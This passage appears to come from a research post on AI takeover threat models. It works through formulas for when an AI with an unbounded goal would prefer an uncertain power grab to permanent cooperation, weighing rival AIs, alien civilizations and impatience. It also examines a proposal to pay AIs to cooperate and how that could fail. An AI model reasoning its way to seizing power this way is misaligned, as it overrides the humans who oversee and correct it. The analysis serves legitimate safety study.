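Rival AIs could be a more serious reason to act quickly. Yudkowsky expects that if there are many superintelligences, at least one will try as hard as it can to get resources, even if most are easygoing. He compares them to people, some of whom stop working after they earn a million dollars while others, like Elon Musk, keep going.

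*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes how much a defender would then need. In its scenario, humans don't let a friendly AI expand into space, and a hostile AI escapes there. The hostile AI could build a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or steer a large asteroid at us. The paper proposes that a defender must take at least enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could build from what it leaves untouched. In the red car case, this rule would give the AI a reason to claim the solar system before anybody else did.

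One reader doubted that the attacker would have the advantage, because large structures in space are fragile and an AI on Earth could wreck a giant laser with a cheap projectile. The reply accepted much of this but pointed out that a hostile AI could build up its strength farther away.

Such a race could be fast. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would dismantle most of Mercury in the last four years of a 31-year project, so a rival that started five years late would barely have begun when the leader finished. The same delay would make almost no difference to a border with aliens 244 million light-years away.

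An AI in such a race would collect resources because of its rivals, and those resources would also give it some protection from aliens. It would start at the same time whether or not aliens exist. The race also depends on several AIs being strong enough to compete and unable to reach an agreement. If one AI is far ahead, or if the AIs can all make binding deals, *h* is smaller.

### Impatience

An AI might also hurry because it values later years less. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a gain that comes a century late is worth only 37% as much. But the same rate makes aliens nearly irrelevant, even to an AI whose goal has no end date.

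According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because much of its value to the AI may have faded by the time it is complete, and an impatient AI is more likely to accept a deal that benefits it sooner. But if an impatient AI did take over, it might be unwilling to wait even a month to spare people.

Sandberg and colleagues describe how an impatient advanced civilization could still wait for a distant reward. If it cared only about the time it experienced, it could pause itself until the reward was ready. Pausing would be dangerous for an AI that hasn't yet taken power, since its developers and rivals would remain active.

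### An unusually early arrival

The calculations above used a first meeting in 488 million years, but it might come much sooner. If it came after 4.88 million years, the AI would lose 3 parts in 100,000 of the volume on that side by delaying a century, a hundred times as much as in the calculations above. But at a constant hazard rate, a meeting that early is roughly a hundred times less likely.

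The earlier the meeting date, the more a delay loses, but early dates are less likely in about the same proportion, so each tenfold range of dates adds a similar amount to the average loss. Averaged over all dates, with the six-step meeting rate of 6 in 10 billion per year, a century's delay loses about 1.5 parts in a million of the volume. That is five times the earlier figure, but still far too little to justify a risky attempt at power.

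Hurrying would also help least against the earliest arrivals. If expanding civilizations exist, the chance that aliens reach Earth within the next century is about 3 in 100 million. An AI that started expanding today at half the speed of light would, after a century, hold a region at most 50 light-years in radius, which contains a few thousand stars. The aliens in Hanson's model might hold a million galaxies. If size matters at all in such a conflict, the AI would lose whether or not it had hurried.

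An AI might use the past to estimate the present danger from aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes moving at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 263,000 bright galaxies if they had left a billion years ago, and from 77 million if they had left 5 billion years ago. At 99% of light speed, the figures are 1.9 million and 388 million. Nobody from any of those galaxies seems to have taken Earth, which suggests that the danger in any one century is very small. A selection effect weakens this inference, though, because we could only have evolved on a planet that nobody had taken.

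### The alternative of never taking power

So far the AI has been choosing when to take power. The alien threat has a larger effect on the AI's decision if the alternative to taking power is to cooperate with people permanently.

Suppose that people will look after the car for as long as the AI cooperates, but will never build defenses against aliens. Cooperation then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the AI takes power, its resources will repel a share *r* of arrivals, and the car survives with probability 1 − *p* + *pr*. Suppose also that the AI loses the car if its attempt fails. Cooperation is then the better choice as long as the attempt's chance of success, *s*, satisfies

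*s* < (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *pr*)

Without aliens, *p* is zero, and cooperation is better unless the attempt is certain to succeed. The table shows how the limit falls with the goal horizon, assuming the resources would repel half of all arrivals.

| Goal horizon | The AI cooperates if its chance of success is below this limit (expanding civilizations certainly exist) | The same limit with a 58% credence that they exist |
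|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.9999985% | 99.9999991% |
| 1 million years | 99.985% | 99.991% |
| 100 million years | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| 1 billion years | 85% | 92% |
| No end | 0% | About 60% |

Distant aliens make no practical difference to an AI whose goal lasts a century, but if its goal has no end, they can make an uncertain attempt at power better than permanent cooperation.

The limits are lower if a failed attempt would probably leave the car unharmed. If only one failure in a hundred led to its loss, the limit for a billion-year goal would fall from 85% to about 5% in the middle column, though the limit for a century would still be 99.99985%. People might also expand into space and defend Earth for their own reasons. If they did this as well as the AI would, the alien threat would again be the same on both sides and cancel out. An AI that is merely waiting could also cooperate now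 and reconsider in a million years.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

Redwood Research's 2026 proposal to meet AIs' easily satisfied preferences uses a similar limit. Developers would first identify things an AI wants that they can easily provide, such as a high score for its work. They would look for a reward that the AI found about as attractive as, say, a 99% chance of getting whichever of these things it wanted most. They would then give the AI that reward on every task unless they caught it undermining their control.

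If the AI's unintended preferences are all cheap to satisfy, it should stay cooperative as long as its chance of taking over is below

*U* × *b*

where *U* is the chance in the lottery, here 0.99, and *b* is the AI's credence that the developers will keep their promise. An AI that is 90% sure of them should cooperate unless it thinks a takeover has at least an 89% chance of success.

Aliens would lower this limit for an AI that cared about a car, because a promise to look after the car would not cover the threat they pose. Multiplying 89% by the limits in the right-hand column above leaves it almost unchanged for a century-long goal, but lowers it to about 82% for a billion-year goal and 53% for a goal with no end.

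Redwood considers preferences about distant places and times hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over what happens far away or in the future. A wish to keep a car red for 20 years might be easy enough to satisfy, but a wish to keep it red forever would not. This proposal therefore can't satisfy the AIs that have the most reason to think about aliens.

Even for preferences that take few resources to satisfy, Redwood lists several ways in which the plan could fail. An AI might not believe its developers will satisfy its preferences, especially if it suspects they have planted its memories of their doing so in the past. It might overestimate its chance of taking over, or become so capable that its confidence was justified. If 90% of what drives an AI takes few resources to satisfy and the other 10% is an ambitious goal, satisfying the 90% could leave the ambitious goal driving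 its behavior.

Developers would also have trouble finding out what an AI wants. In the proposal's own test of a version of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. The procedure works best for wants that developers can satisfy separately on each task, because they can then offer different rewards and compare the AI's choices. It works badly for a want that all copies of the AI share and that developers can satisfy only once, such as having its weights stored permanently. Keeping one particular car red is the same kind of want. Developers can't test different outcomes for the same car, so they would have to rely on asking the AI what it would accept.
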